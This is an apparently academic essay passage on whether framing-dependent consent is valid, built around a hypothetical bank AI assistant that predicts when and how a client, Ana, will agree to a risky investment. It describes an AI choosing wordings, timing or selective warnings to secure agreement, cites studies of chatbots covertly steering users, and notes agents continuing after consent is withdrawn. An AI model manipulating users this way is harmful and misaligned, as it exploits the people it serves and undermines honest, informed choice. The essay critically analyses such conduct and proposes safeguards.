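Jason Hanna thinks that consent which depends on how a choice is framed leads to a paradox. If a patient would agree to surgery described as having a "90% survival rate" but refuse it if described as having a "10% mortality rate", she seems both to have given up her right against the operation and to have kept it. *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent* argues against Hanna that being prone to switch in this way doesn't by itself make a consent invalid. Chwang (2015) holds that framing effects invalidate consent in medicine but not usually elsewhere. If medicine is different because patients depend on someone who knows much more and has a duty to inform them, clients of a financial adviser may be in the same position.

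The salesman's customer probably did consent, but an assistant can do much more to get a yes than the salesman did. Suppose there are twenty accurate ways to put the question, and Ana would say yes to only one of them. An assistant that picked one at random would get a yes 5% of the time, while one that could predict her answers could get a yes every time. Her answer would then show only that a persuasive wording existed. The argument from certainty is strong here, because the assistant decides whether she says yes, not only whether she is asked.

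Even if Ana's consent were valid, the request for it could be wrong. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* accepts that nobody should frame a choice to steer people into harm. It says that since some frame is unavoidable, a doctor should choose the one that leads patients towards what they want. It discusses a man on a crowded train who can't help bumping into people, but who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. The crowd doesn't excuse him, and the need to choose some wording doesn't excuse an assistant that chooses the wording most likely to ruin Ana. By this standard, her consent could permit the investment while the bank remained to blame for how it got her to agree.

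People may not notice when software does this. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two randomised studies, with 2,012 participants in total, of chatbots that steered people towards sponsored books. Only 22.3% of the people a chatbot tried to persuade said they had noticed any bias. Most kept their book even after the researchers explained what the chatbot had done. They may have been happy with it, or may just have thought it wasn't worth the trouble of returning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, so a rule against "manipulative" requests wouldn't settle Ana's case by itself.

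### Regret and the duty of care

Foreseen regret matters little in itself, but it can be a sign of something that matters more. If the assistant expects Ana to say "nobody told me about the ten years", she is missing a fact. If it expects her to say "I'd never have done it on a Monday", it has chosen a moment when she was unusually likely to agree. If it expects her only to be sorry that she lost, her regret doesn't weaken her consent. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how real conversations with language models can disempower people, similarly distinguishes regret over actions that an AI distorted from a deliberate choice that turned out badly. Later approval can't repair a consent, just as later regret can't undo one. Holt came to love the first child, but that doesn't show that Holt freely agreed to have it.

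In the Duty to protect case, Ana's yes permits the assistant to move her money but does not remove its duty of care, just as Healey's surgeon still has a duty to choose the better procedure. This also explains how the two claims in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* can both be true, since responsibility for using a service can pass to the user while the agent keeps a duty to protect the user.

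The bank might ask Ana to waive the duty of care, but the assistant can predict her answer to that too. If nearly every client clicks "I agree", a duty that ends with that click protects almost nobody. In *Reeves*, Lord Hoffmann similarly refused to let the prisoner's act cancel a duty to guard him against that act. Ana should be able to give up the bank's protection, but doing so should take more than the kind of agreement the duty exists to guard against.

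### What could restore the shift

If something is wrong with the way the assistant got Ana's consent, it could try to get better consent, perhaps by telling her about the forecast before she answers. But telling her may change what she does.

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this with a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first box always held $1. The researchers told them that an AI had predicted their choice and put $3 in the second box if it predicted they would take only that one, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already fixed, so taking both always paid a dollar more. In the first study, 41 of 100 people gave up the sure dollar. When a random wheel determined the second box's contents instead, 26 of 100 did. Across the first two studies,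 mentioning an AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39.

No AI had predicted anything, so the effect came entirely from what people believed. Unlike in Ana's case, the payment depended on the prediction, which gave people a reason to think about it, and they learned the prediction only after they had chosen. The experiment shows that a forecast can become part of how people reason about a choice, but not whether "I expect you to say yes" would make Ana more or less likely to agree.

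If hearing the forecast made Ana less likely to agree, the assistant would have trouble stating it truthfully. Suppose she dislikes being predictable, so that each percentage point in the announced forecast takes half a point off her 95% chance of agreeing. If she hears "95%", her chance of agreeing falls to 47.5% and the announcement is false. The only forecast that would be true after she heard it is about 63%, because half of 63 is roughly 32, and 95 minus 32 is 63. The assistant can disclose either the 95% it predicted before speaking or the 63% it predicts once she has heard that figure.

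Disclosing what an assistant is trying to do seems more useful than disclosing that it is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. With no disclosure, their support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated, it rose by 13.1 points. When people also read the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim, it rose by only 6.3 points. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so they learned little from the label.

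The participants were judging policies, not risking their savings. The disclosure also removed only half of the persuasive effect, and even that benefit might wear off as people got used to it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* finds that disclosures modelled on those of online shops don't seem to be enough. Still, "I chose this evening because you usually say yes when you're tired" would give Ana a reason to wait, unlike "I am an AI".

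The assistant could also give her the reasons against investing. This is worth doing even if it expects her to agree anyway, because she would then have rejected those reasons herself. But an assistant that can predict her answers can also predict which warnings she will ignore, and a bank that wanted the sale could have it give only those. *Defending Consent in Privacy Law* (Frischmann and Rajtmajer, 2026) proposes a stricter test for privacy agreements, under which companies would need evidence that a person had actually understood. Frischmann and Rajtmajer point out that companies already collect such evidence in online training courses. The assistant could ask Ana to state the chance of a loss and the length of the lock-in before it placed an order. But it is easy to pass an online training course without thinking, so a correct answer would be better evidence that she had the facts than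 that she had weighed them.

A waiting period addresses problems with the timing of a decision better than problems with the facts. If the assistant predicts a 95% chance that Ana will agree on Friday night and a 40% chance on Monday morning, a delay until Monday protects her from a decision that depends on when she is asked. If the chance is 95% on both days, the delay gains her little and may cost her a good price. The forecast can therefore help decide when a delay is worthwhile. Ana might object that a bank has no business making an adult wait. That objection is fair if she brought the idea to the bank herself, but much weaker if the assistant suggested it. She must also be able to change her mind during the delay. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when a user withdraws consent partway through a task, another AI agent may continue anyway.

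An independent adviser could catch a missing fact or a slanted question, and would have no reason to want Ana to say yes. But human advice costs money, and the people who most need it may be least able to pay. A second AI system would be cheaper, though it might make the same mistakes if it ran on the same model. The bank could also predict which advisers would approve and send Ana to one of them, so she or a regulator should choose the adviser. A human would not necessarily put less pressure on her than an AI. In imagined everyday versions of the Newcomb choice, Naito and Shirado found that people gave up the sure gain in 36.6% of cases when a human expert had predicted their choice, 26.7% when an AI had, and 10.6% when there was no prediction.

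Suppose the bank adopts all four remedies and the assistant still expects Ana to agree. Her consent would then be well informed, and it would be wrong to refuse her just because the assistant predicted it. The bank would still have to explain why the assistant raised the investment when it expected her to agree. It could avoid that question by listing the investment and its odds where Ana can find them and letting her bring it up.
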